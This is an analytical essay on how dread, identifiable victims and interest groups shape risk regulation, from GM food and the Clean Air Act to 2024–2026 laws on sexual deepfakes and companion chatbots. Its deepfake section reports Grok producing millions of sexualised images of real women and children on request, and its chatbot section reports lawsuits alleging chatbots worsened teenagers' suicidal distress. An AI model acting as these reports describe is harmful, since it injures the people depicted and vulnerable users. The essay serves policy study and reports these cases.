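Europeans had a particular reason for distrust when shipments of American GM soya arrived in autumn 1996. That March, the British government had announced that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. In an essay for IDDRI, a French policy institute, the political scientist David Vogel attributes Europe's new strictness partly to such regulatory failures, along with political changes and the growing role of the EU. The Scholars Strategy Network describes one such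 political change. Sweden, Finland and Austria, all "green" countries, joined the EU in 1995, the year Republicans hostile to regulation took control of the US Congress.

In a 2016 review, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no sign that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than other foods. In a 2018 Pew survey, 49 percent of Americans still said GM foods were worse for people's health. Yet the main federal response to this worry was a 2016 law that required companies to disclose GM ingredients and overrode stricter state labelling rules. Similar worries can evidently lead to a near-ban or to a labelling rule, depending on which institutions deal with them.

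### A random sample of risks

GM food helped give Europe a reputation for caution. The Regulatory Review describes a reversal around 1990, from usually stricter American rules to usually stricter European ones. *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) questioned the simple contrast between a cautious Europe and a risk-taking America. Mad cow disease in donated blood is one counterexample. American regulators were stricter about it than most European ones and turned away donors who had spent long periods in Britain.

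Anyone can pick examples to suit either side. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, called choosing cases by convenience or prominence "an invitation to bias and error". They compiled 2,878 distinct risks from 403 lists in the academic literature and elsewhere, drew 100 at random, and compared American and European regulation of each for every year from 1970 to 2004.

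Two researchers independently gave each risk a yearly score of +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers couldn't tell. They then settled their differences. They also weighted each score by how confident they were in it.

Averaged over all 100 risks and 35 years, the score was close to zero. Europe did become relatively stricter after about 1990, but by 2004 its lead was still less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The individual risks followed very different paths:

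| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Oscillating or other complex pattern | 12 |

Twelve of the 33 ties were recorded only because the researchers found no information on any regulation. Each risk also counted equally, so a minor recreational hazard affected the average as much as a major pollutant. If Europe were much stricter on a few major risks and slightly laxer on many trivial ones, the average would not show it. The argument over method continued for years. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) were still replying to reviewers of their own later book and of Vogel's rival one. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality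 of Precaution*, conclude from the researchers' book that both sides apply precaution selectively, to different risks.

This makes it hard to explain law by the characteristics of hazards alone, since the hazards were the same on both sides of the Atlantic. But the scores don't test the dread prediction directly, because they compare two places and can't show whether either regulates dreaded hazards more strictly than others. A direct test would require scoring the absolute strictness of the rules on a random sample of hazards and comparing those scores with dread ratings, perhaps from the Basel norms.

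Nuclear power, gene splicing and GM food are famous partly because they frightened people and governments reacted. Frightening technologies that legislatures never acted on are easier to forget, so these three cases can't show how often dread leads to law. Gene splicing still shows that dread and novelty together don't guarantee a national statute. Air pollution can help test whether a harm can attract strict law without much dread.

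### Air pollution

Air pollution was a typical diffuse harm in that it shortened many lives a little, came from thousands of sources, and had been part of city life for generations. Dread-risk psychology would therefore predict late, mild regulation. But the Clean Air Act of 1970, which the Senate passed without an opposing vote, was one of the strictest environmental laws any country had adopted.

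The Act required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common pollutants, strict enough to protect health with an adequate margin of safety. The courts later confirmed that the agency may not consider cost when it sets these limits. Carmakers had to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90 percent within about five years, although they had no proven way to do it. Congress later postponed the deadline.

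The timing fits a rise in public concern better than it fits a sudden disaster. Smog killed 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948 and thousands in London in 1952, but over the next two decades Congress mostly paid for research and encouraged the states to act. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who put air and water pollution among the three problems most in need of government attention rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* recounts that the White House reportedly noticed such polls. About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent in 1972, then competed to offer the tougher bill.

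Air pollution was easier to regulate because people could see it and knew whom to blame, since smokestacks and exhaust pipes had owners. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA in the 1980s, told EPA Journal that the worst pollution of the early years had been "all too obvious". Someone who suspects that software rejected their job application can't see the problem or tell whom to blame.

But dread was also present in 1970. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut told a rally in New York that "this planet may soon die" (Vogel 1987). Fear for the whole planet may have helped to pass a law about everyday smoke. If so, talk of catastrophe supported action on a diffuse harm, which is the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Nobody surveyed the public on the nine scales in 1970, so it is impossible to tell how much of the demand came from fear and how much from irritation at filthy air.

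The law's benefits far exceeded its costs. In 1997 the EPA estimated that air pollution controls between 1970 and 1990 had brought benefits worth about $22 trillion, at a cost of about $0.5 trillion. The agency was judging its own programme, but even if it had overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still exceed the costs. The law did less well at putting the worst dangers first. According to The Wilson Quarterly (1987), Congress treated smog, an irritant, as just as urgent as lead and arsenic, which are much more dangerous.

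### Whose priorities the EPA followed

By the mid-1980s the EPA had dealt with much of the visible pollution and wanted to know what to do next. For *Unfinished Business*, a study published in February 1987, about 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems separately by cancer risk, other health risks, ecological damage and "welfare effects" such as damage to materials. Richard Morgenstern, whose office ran the study, describes the method in Morgenstern (1987), *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*.

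The results embarrassed the agency because its priorities matched public opinion better than they matched its own experts' estimates of risk. The table combines Morgenstern's account of where the agency put its effort with the polls and rankings in EPA Journal.

| Problem | Public concern (rank of 15) | Experts' view of the risk | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | High (1) | Medium or low | High |
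| Chemical plant accidents | High (3) | Mixed | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | Medium (6) | High for health | Low |
| Pesticides on food | Medium (7) | Medium to high | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | Low (10) | High for health | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | Low (11) | High for health | Low |
| Global warming | Low (15) | High for ecology and welfare | Low |

The table exaggerates the disagreement because it leaves out problems on which the public and the experts agreed. Both worried about outdoor air pollution, for example.

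Public opinion and expert judgement differed most clearly on hazardous waste. In the polls, 76 percent of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, and the same share wanted more regulation of industrial toxic waste. Only 16 percent thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health. The experts agreed that some sites were very dangerous but pointed out that few people lived near them. Indoor air pollution, by contrast, reaches nearly everyone. Frederick Allen, a member of the EPA task force, explained in EPA Journal that such risks come from familiar sources with obvious benefits and that there is nobody to blame for them.

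Chemical plant accidents don't fit the dread prediction, though the preceding evidence looks like strong support for it. They are sudden and can kill thousands of people, as a gas leak in Bhopal, India, did in December 1984, and the American public ranked them third. Yet Morgenstern lists accidental releases among the problems that received little EPA effort. Congress responded in 1986 mainly by making companies disclose their hazardous chemicals. The EPA did devote money and staff to waste seeping slowly through the ground, which kills few people at once.

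The match between opinion and effort also doesn't show which came first. Congress created the Superfund programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites in 1980, two years after families at Love Canal, in New York State, discovered that their neighbourhood stood on a chemical dump. The polls came four to six years after the law, when news of the clean-up programme may itself have kept people worried.

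The EPA also had less choice than the comparison implies. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, attributed part of the mismatch to the dozen or so statutes that governed the agency, each with its own standards. The agency had no clear authority over indoor air, for example, so it would have done little about indoor pollution even if the public had feared it. This doesn't settle whether law followed dread, because legislators may have followed public fear when they wrote the statutes. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) mentions abandoned drums of waste and pesticide residues among the problems behind more than a dozen major federal laws.

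The expert ranking has limits too. The data had gaps, so the experts relied heavily on judgement. They ranked the risk that remained after existing controls, so a problem could look small because the agency was controlling it well. Morgenstern gives industrial water pollution as an example, though he adds that hazardous waste looked small even without a long history of effort to control it. The study also ignored the cost of reducing each risk. The EPA Science Advisory Board later had 39 outside experts review the exercise.

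### What it costs to save a year of life

Economists compare safety measures by their cost per life-year saved:

cost per life-year = (cost of the measure − money it saves) / years of life it saves

A measure that costs $10 million, saves $2 million in medical bills and adds a total of 200 years to people's lives costs $40,000 per life-year. If governments cared only about lengthening lives, they would pay roughly the same for an extra year of life in every field.

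*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 American measures. The median cost per life-year saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. Toxins such as asbestos, benzene and radiation seem more frightening than car crashes, so many readers concluded that fear was making Americans overpay. In a follow-up study, Tengs and the policy analyst John Graham, who called the present pattern of spending "statistical murder", calculated that spending the same money more efficiently could save 60,200 more lives a year.

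That conclusion doesn't follow, because many of the measures were never put into effect, so no money was being spent on them that could be redirected to save lives. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling checked them in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). Nine of the ten most expensive were toxin controls, and no agency put any of the nine into effect. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year, was never even proposed. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study, the EPA implemented only 11.

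Tengs replied that companies might have adopted some of the controls without a rule. Heinzerling found this implausible because the controls were expensive and brought companies little benefit. She also objected that the calculation ignored benefits other than saving lives, such as healthier ecosystems. By Tengs and Graham's own figures, less than 2 percent of the possible gain came from moving money within the EPA, and over half came from medicine.

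Heinzerling's findings weaken both the dread prediction and the critics' case against regulation. Agencies often rejected the most expensive toxin controls because they cost too much, which regulators who simply followed public fear would not have done. The data also contain no dread ratings, so the link between fear and cost is a guess based on each measure's category.

### Whether dread is irrational

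Some critics think laws driven by dread cause deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people who picture a terrible outcome tend to neglect how unlikely it is. If that neglect leads a government to close a safe reactor and burn coal instead, pollution from the coal kills people.

But reasonable people care about more than annual deaths. Lee Thomas acknowledged to EPA Journal that *Unfinished Business* had left out whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fair, although the public gives these qualities great weight. Fairness can justify spending more on a few families beside a waste dump than the national death toll alone would, since they bear a danger from which others profit. The polls on hazardous waste fit this explanation, because most people knew they were not personally in danger but still wanted stricter rules.

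People can also reasonably care whether deaths come all at once. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people a year, one at a time in separate accidents, while another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people together. Both cause 100 expected deaths a year, but the disaster could also overwhelm hospitals and wipe out whole communities. A simple way to allow for this is to count an event that kills N people as N^1.2 instead of N. The separate accidents still count as 100, but the disaster counts as 0.001 × 100,000^1.2, or 1,000, which is ten times as much.

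The exponent of 1.2 is arbitrary, and someone who thinks every death matters equally would set it at 1. A person who prefers a higher exponent is expressing a value, not making a mistake about probability. Clahsen and colleagues similarly distinguish disagreements over how to interpret evidence from disagreements over which risks are acceptable. Better information can settle the first kind but may not settle the second.

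Such values can justify particular policies only up to a point. By Gohlke and colleagues' figures, nuclear plants would have to kill about 76,000 people every year to match coal's death rate. Someone who prefers coal to nuclear power on safety grounds must either expect disasters on that scale or consider a nuclear death hundreds of times worse than a death from coal smoke. Some respondents in the 1979 study did expect that many deaths in a disastrous year, but expecting them every year would be a factual error, whatever one thinks about fairness.

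Researchers can check public fears about coal and nuclear power against decades of death records. No such records exist for loss of control over AI, so an expert who tells the public that its dread is excessive is also relying on judgement. The experts who ranked environmental problems for the EPA often had to do the same, but they at least had data on about thirty hazardous air pollutants, which they could use to guess about the rest.

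## How identifiable victims speed up laws on deepfakes and chatbots

Legislators took up sexual deepfakes and chatbots quickly, although the dread prediction ranks both well behind engineered pandemics because neither can kill thousands of people at once. In most of these debates, the legislators knew victims by name. The United States made sharing sexual deepfakes a federal crime in 2025, the European Union banned the software that makes them in 2026, and more than a dozen American states now regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner.

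### How one case becomes a law

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send a lot of money to help one little girl who needs an operation, but hardly react to news that a tax cut will cause a few more deaths in hospitals. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 for an unrelated task and then invited them to give some of it to charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

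The identifiable victim effect may be much weaker than this. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis put the average correlation at 0.05, and a 2023 replication by Maier, Wong and Feldman with about 1,000 people found no effect. But victims can matter in politics even if strangers don't give them more money. A teenager can testify to a committee, and her mother can keep contacting a senator's office until she gets a reply.

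Besides arousing sympathy, a victim's story can make a harm seem more common. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge frequency partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to argue that the story of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide, makes such deaths seem more common than they may be. The story also affects parents strongly, because people engage more with information they can relate to themselves.

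Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how alarm spreads. Most people know little about a hazard, so they treat other people's alarm as evidence. As they repeat the warnings, examples come to mind more easily and more people become alarmed. Anyone with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming heartless, so people appear to agree more than they do. Activists and politicians, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, can start this cascade on purpose by publicising a well-chosen case. Love Canal is one of their main examples.

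Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, proposed a broader framework in 1988, the social amplification of risk. They treat an event as a signal about a hazard that reporters, campaigners and agencies strengthen or weaken as they pass it on. A strong signal can lead to lawsuits, lost sales and new rules far from the original victims. Because signals can also weaken, the framework covers serious harms that get little attention, which the theory of availability cascades doesn't. But it does little to predict which signals will grow.

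In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or community and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Such events help groups that already want a law. Congress had argued for over a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

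All these ideas help explain when legislators act. Dread alone can't easily explain why they ignore a harm for years and then act within months, because a hazard's dread rating changes slowly. The ideas have different implications for whether the resulting law is a good one. In a cascade, people come to believe more than the evidence supports, while a focusing event may draw attention to a problem that was serious all along.

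### Sexual deepfakes in the United States

Virginia banned sharing sexual deepfakes in 2019 by extending its existing law on real images to faked ones, and California let victims sue later that year. By early 2024, roughly ten states had similar laws. Representative Joe Morelle had introduced a bill in May 2023 to make sharing such images a federal crime, but it did not advance.

In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the social network X. One post got more than 45 million views before X removed it. Within a week, Senator Dick Durbin and colleagues from both parties responded by introducing the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it unanimously in July, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Some senators had disliked it too. Stepman reports in *Cruz Announces Bill to Crack Down on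 'Deepfake' Revenge Porn* that Senator Cynthia Lummis thought it would "stifle American technological innovation".

The federal law that did pass began with a little-known victim, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas. On 2 October 2023 she woke to frantic texts from a friend. According to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025), a fellow student had used AI to make ordinary photographs of her and her friends look like nudes. Within a day, faked pictures of nine girls were circulating at the school. Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, began contacting legislators in December. Senator Ted Cruz's office replied the following April, a few months after the Swift images. Those images may have made his staff more interested in Berry's case, but nothing in the published history confirms it.

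Cruz presented the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 18 June 2024. He said in WTOP's *Teen says classmate’s ‘deepfakes’ turned her photos into nudes* (2024) that it would give people the right to force technology companies to remove such images within 48 hours. This remedy came directly from Berry's experience. For months, Snapchat had left up the accounts that spread the pictures, and it removed them only after Cruz told his staff to contact the company.

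The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) describes a law that makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person, real or faked. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Within 48 hours of a request from the person depicted, platforms must also remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal requirement.

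The sponsors drew attention to the victims throughout. When Senator Cory Booker blocked a quick vote in 2024, Cruz warned that his objection would leave "the next Francesca, the next Elliston, or the next Gavin" without help, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’ Blocked*. Francesca Mani was a New Jersey teenager who also campaigned for the bill. The Dallas Express reported that the Senate passed it unanimously that December, and FastDemocracy's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* lists Booker among the cosponsors when Cruz reintroduced it in January 2025. Booker's shift looks like a response to the social pressure that Kuran and Sunstein describe, but the sponsors may simply have dealt with his objections.

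The Senate passed the new version in February and the House in April, by 409 votes to 2 (Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*). By then First Lady Melania Trump had taken up the cause and brought Berry to the president's address to Congress. President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Cruz told The Texas Tribune that "Elliston was the impetus for this bill".

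Berry's case wasn't a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because her mother, McAdams, had to persist for months before Cruz's office learned of it. The Swift images fit the definition much better. McAdams and Cruz acted more like availability entrepreneurs, although the term seems unkind to a mother whose daughter really was a victim.

### Grok and the European ban

Nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, have been popular since 2017, according to Euronews (2026). There were therefore victims in Europe for eight years before the event that led it to ban the apps.

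On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, generated by Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly on X. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. The figure for children is less certain because it comes from 101 images in a sample of 20,000.

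Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok operated on a much larger scale, and it did so in public on a major platform with a well-known owner, so it was easy to find someone to blame.

Six weeks earlier, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Its AI section was meant to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and delay the requirements for high-risk systems, but it didn't include a ban on nudification. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reports that 57 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) from across the political spectrum asked the Commission for a ban on 15 January. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that the lead MEPs still left it out of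 their first draft of Parliament's position.

France and Spain pushed for the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the omnibus without it. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reports that national governments added the ban to their position on 10 March. A day later, the Commission confirmed that existing law didn't ban AI systems capable of making these images. Michael McNamara, one of the lead MEPs, told Euronews that legislators had seen the omnibus "as an opportunity" to close this gap.

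Parliament approved its position in March by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May, and Parliament's final vote in June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act*). These votes covered the whole package, so the abstentions are weak evidence of how much support the ban itself had. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

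Grok was only part of the reason for this speed. The omnibus also had to pass before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have started to apply. A separate law on nudification would not have had that deadline and would probably have taken longer.

The EU's ban on AI nudification apps has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. On the first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*).

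The EU ban on AI nudifiers still lets providers sell systems that could make such images if they build in adequate safeguards. A Luxembourg official called it "not a strict prohibition" in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026). In June, only eight of the 27 member states had chosen an authority to enforce it, and many authorities still lacked the legal power to act.

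### Chatbots and minors

The chatbot laws followed lawsuits by bereaved parents. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, that February. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Both suits alleged that a chatbot had worsened a boy's distress instead of directing him to help, and the companies contested the claims.

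The public learned of each death months later, mainly through the lawsuit. In focusing events of this kind, the families and their lawyers partly choose the date and the facts that reporters see first, which nobody can do with an oil spill.

In May 2025, New York enacted a law requiring companion-chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of self-harm and to tell users they are not talking to a human. In California, state senator Steve Padilla had introduced a similar bill, SB 243, in January, three months after Garcia's suit. Garcia campaigned for it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. California's law requires operators to have a plan for preventing suicide and self-harm content, remind minors every three hours to take a break, and take measures against producing sexual content for them (MultiState, *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). It exempts customer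 service bots, video game bots and voice assistants.

On 16 September 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Six weeks later, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. It would make companies check users' ages and bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

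Congress then stalled on broader child safety legislation. The House passed a package in June (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026)). In August a Senate committee advanced four rival bills, some on chatbots, and several senators had called the House version "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

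States moved faster. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 14 companion-chatbot or similar laws by July, in six Democratic-controlled states and eight Republican-controlled ones. Most build on the laws in California and New York. The parties differ on details, and Republican bills are more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight.

Some states went further than California. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup lobbying group Engine, reports that Oregon lets individuals sue and that Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. Some legislators had adopted criminal penalties for developers less than two years after a single lawsuit.

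Whether this counts as a cascade depends on how common the harm is. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, thinks policymakers are giving in to a familiar "legislative reflex" and warns them against moral panic. The named cases are few compared with the number of teenagers who use chatbots. But OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure suggests that a protocol for such conversations addresses a common situation, though it doesn't show that chatbots cause suicides, and many of those users may have received good advice.

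For the Grok episode, a cascade is a poor explanation. Nobody needed to exaggerate the number of images, because researchers could count them.

### Did the event create the bill or speed it up?

An event can inspire a new bill or speed up one that legislators have already written, and the delays in these two cases are very different. The table measures each delay from the event or, for chatbots, from the lawsuit that made the death widely known.

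| Measure | Event | Did the measure exist first? | Time from event |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Images of Elliston Berry, October 2023 | No, but Morelle's bill did | 19½ months to law |
| DEFIANCE Act | Images of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | No, but Morelle's bill did | 6 months to pass the Senate, no House vote in that Congress |
| EU nudification ban | Grok, from 31 December 2025 | The omnibus did, without a ban | 7 months to law, 11 to application |
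| British offence of creating deepfakes | Grok, from 31 December 2025 | Yes, in an Act from 2025 | About 2 weeks until the government sped it up |
| California's SB 243 | Setzer lawsuit, October 2024 | No | 12 months to law |
| California's SB 243 | Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | Yes | 7 weeks to law |
| GUARD Act | Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | No | 8 months to pass a Senate committee |

Action came within weeks where legislators had already done the work. In Britain, the clearest case, Parliament had already created the offence and the government only had to bring it into force sooner, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. The Grok case also revived the DEFIANCE Act, and the Senate passed a new version in January 2026.

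The Raine lawsuit can't have sped up SB 243 much, although the bill became law seven weeks after the suit. California's legislature finishes its work in mid-September, and the governor had until mid-October to sign or veto its bills, so SB 243 would have become law at about the same time anyway. The suit may have won the bill votes or made a veto harder.

How fast these laws seem depends even more on when the count starts. The TAKE IT DOWN Act came nearly eight years after the first popular nudification apps appeared in 2017, and the European ban about nine years after. Legislators acted quickly once a case had their attention, but they had overlooked thousands of earlier victims.

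These cases are also a biased sample, since they are well known partly because laws followed. In 2023 Belgian newspapers reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change. They gave him a false name to protect his family. No comparable wave of chatbot laws followed, perhaps because he was an adult, because fewer people used chatbots then, or because readers couldn't identify him.

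### What the nine scales leave out

In the illustrative scoring earlier, sexual deepfakes averaged 4.2 out of 7 on dread, compared with 6.6 for an AI-enabled bioweapon. A teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot might score about 4.4, assuming 6 each for gut-level dread and severity, 5 for lack of control, 4 for involuntariness and 1 for killing many people at once. Based on these scores, we would expect lawmakers to regulate both harms neither first nor last, and with moderate rules.

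The rules are strict. The EU put nudification on the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which also includes social scoring by governments and carries the law's highest fines. People who publish sexual deepfakes in the United States can go to prison. If dread determines how strict rules are, the scales used to measure dread must be missing part of what people dread.

In a 1988 manual on explaining risks to the public, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Slovic listed whether a hazard has identifiable victims and whether it affects children, along with dread and control. The nine scales from 1978, which researchers still use, include neither identifiable victims nor effects on children. A study that added them could test whether they predict demand for regulation better than catastrophic potential does.

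Dread-risk psychology also seems to leave out blame. A person who makes a fake nude of a classmate does so deliberately, and an app that advertises the service has no innocent explanation. Anger and disgust at such people don't depend on how many could die. Lung disease from air pollution is far deadlier than deepfakes, but it usually has no single culprit.

The dread-risk scales also average ratings from the public, while legislators may be thinking of the risk to themselves. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography, or about one in six of the women. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images that were still live, and many of the others appeared on pages that advertised nudification tools or in leftover search results. The audit came out after Parliament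 had voted, so it can't have caused the ban. But female politicians had long been targets, so MEPs could have imagined being targeted without it.

### Agreement, cost and existing laws

The laws may also have passed quickly for other reasons. Nearly everyone agrees that using software to make fake nude images of a schoolgirl is wrong, the rules may cost large companies little, and legislators had older laws to copy. All of this was already true in 2019, so it can't explain why the laws came when they did, but it may explain why these events led to laws when others haven't.

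Agreement that a wrong was done is the weakest of these explanations by itself, because legislators can agree completely about the victims and still argue for years about the remedy. That agreement was strong throughout the years when Congress did nothing. One example is the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make social media platforms protect minors from harmful design. Senators introduced it in 2022, parents who had lost children campaigned for it, and the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024. In August 2026 a Senate committee again approved it unanimously, but the two chambers still disagreed (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

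Cost better explains how quickly these laws pass. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which mostly requires them to remove pictures they don't want to host. Markéta Gregorová, an MEP who worked on the European ban, told Soares that the cost for most providers "will be minimal" because they already had safeguards. Nudification apps stand to lose their whole business, but they have little support in any parliament. MultiState found that most of the deepfake laws states passed in 2025 punish people who make or share images and put no duty on companies.

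Two California bills come close to a natural experiment on how a bill's strictness affects its chances of becoming law. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, which requires warnings and protocols, he vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. The same legislature had passed both bills in the same season, while the same teenagers' deaths were in the news. Newsom objected that the stricter bill might amount to a total ban for minors. Its supporters then turned it into a ballot initiative, according to Engine.

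But low compliance costs aren't enough to get a bill passed either. The DEFIANCE Act mainly lets victims sue the people who make and share deepfakes, so it requires less of large platforms than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does, yet it stalled in the House. Companies also don't simply accept any bill that looks inexpensive to follow. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot bills so that they exempt some key products. A law can pass quickly both because it protects children and because companies have narrowed what it covers.

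Existing laws helped with deepfakes. By 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, states had spent 12 years passing laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, and Congress had given victims a right to sue in 2022. The highest courts of six states had upheld such laws against free-speech challenges. Legislators could extend them to faked images with few changes, as Virginia had in 2019. The 48-hour rule also resembles the notice system that copyright owners have used with websites since 1998, and it drew the critics such rules usually draw. Representative Thomas Massie, one of the two who voted no, called the law "ripe for abuse" because people might use it to censor lawful content.

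States had less to copy for companion chatbots in 2025, and only California and New York passed laws on them. In 2026 other states could start from those two laws, and within six months 14 had passed laws based on them or similar to them. Ambrose complains that many of the bills borrow age checks and bans from social media law, where she says they haven't worked. If she's right, copying existing laws can help states legislate faster but doesn't necessarily improve the laws they pass.

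Federal politics gave states another reason to focus on child safety. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome, but the order listed child safety among the subjects that federal rules should leave to states. Brennen thinks this may have reduced the order's chilling effect on chatbot bills, although he expects the topic would have attracted plenty of attention anyway. Legislators who wanted to regulate AI in 2026 could therefore choose a subject where parents had lost children, a model law already existed and a federal lawsuit was less likely.

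## Why laws on discrimination and job loss stall

In May 2024 Colorado adopted the first broad American law against discrimination by AI systems. Two years later it repealed the law, which had never taken effect, while more states were passing laws on deepfakes and chatbots. Dread-risk psychology can explain this, since hiring software frightens few people. An older theory about which groups manage to organise can also explain it, without reference to fear.

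### Who pays and who gains

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake usually out-organise large groups whose members each have little at stake. If a large group wins a new law, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing, so most leave the work to others. This free riding is less of a problem in a small group, where each member's contribution makes a visible difference.

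The OpenStax textbook chapter *Special Interest Politics* gives the example of a clean-air rule that would cost ten companies $8 million each and be worth $10 to every American. The total cost is $80 million and the total benefit is about $3.4 billion. Suppose that a $1 million campaign could raise or lower the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. A campaign for the rule would be worth $340 million to the public. But someone who gave $1 to it would raise the rule's chance of passing by only one ten-millionth, which is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent to them. A campaign against the rule would save each company $800,000 on average. Two companies could split the $1 million and each come out $300,000 ahead, even if the other eight did nothing.

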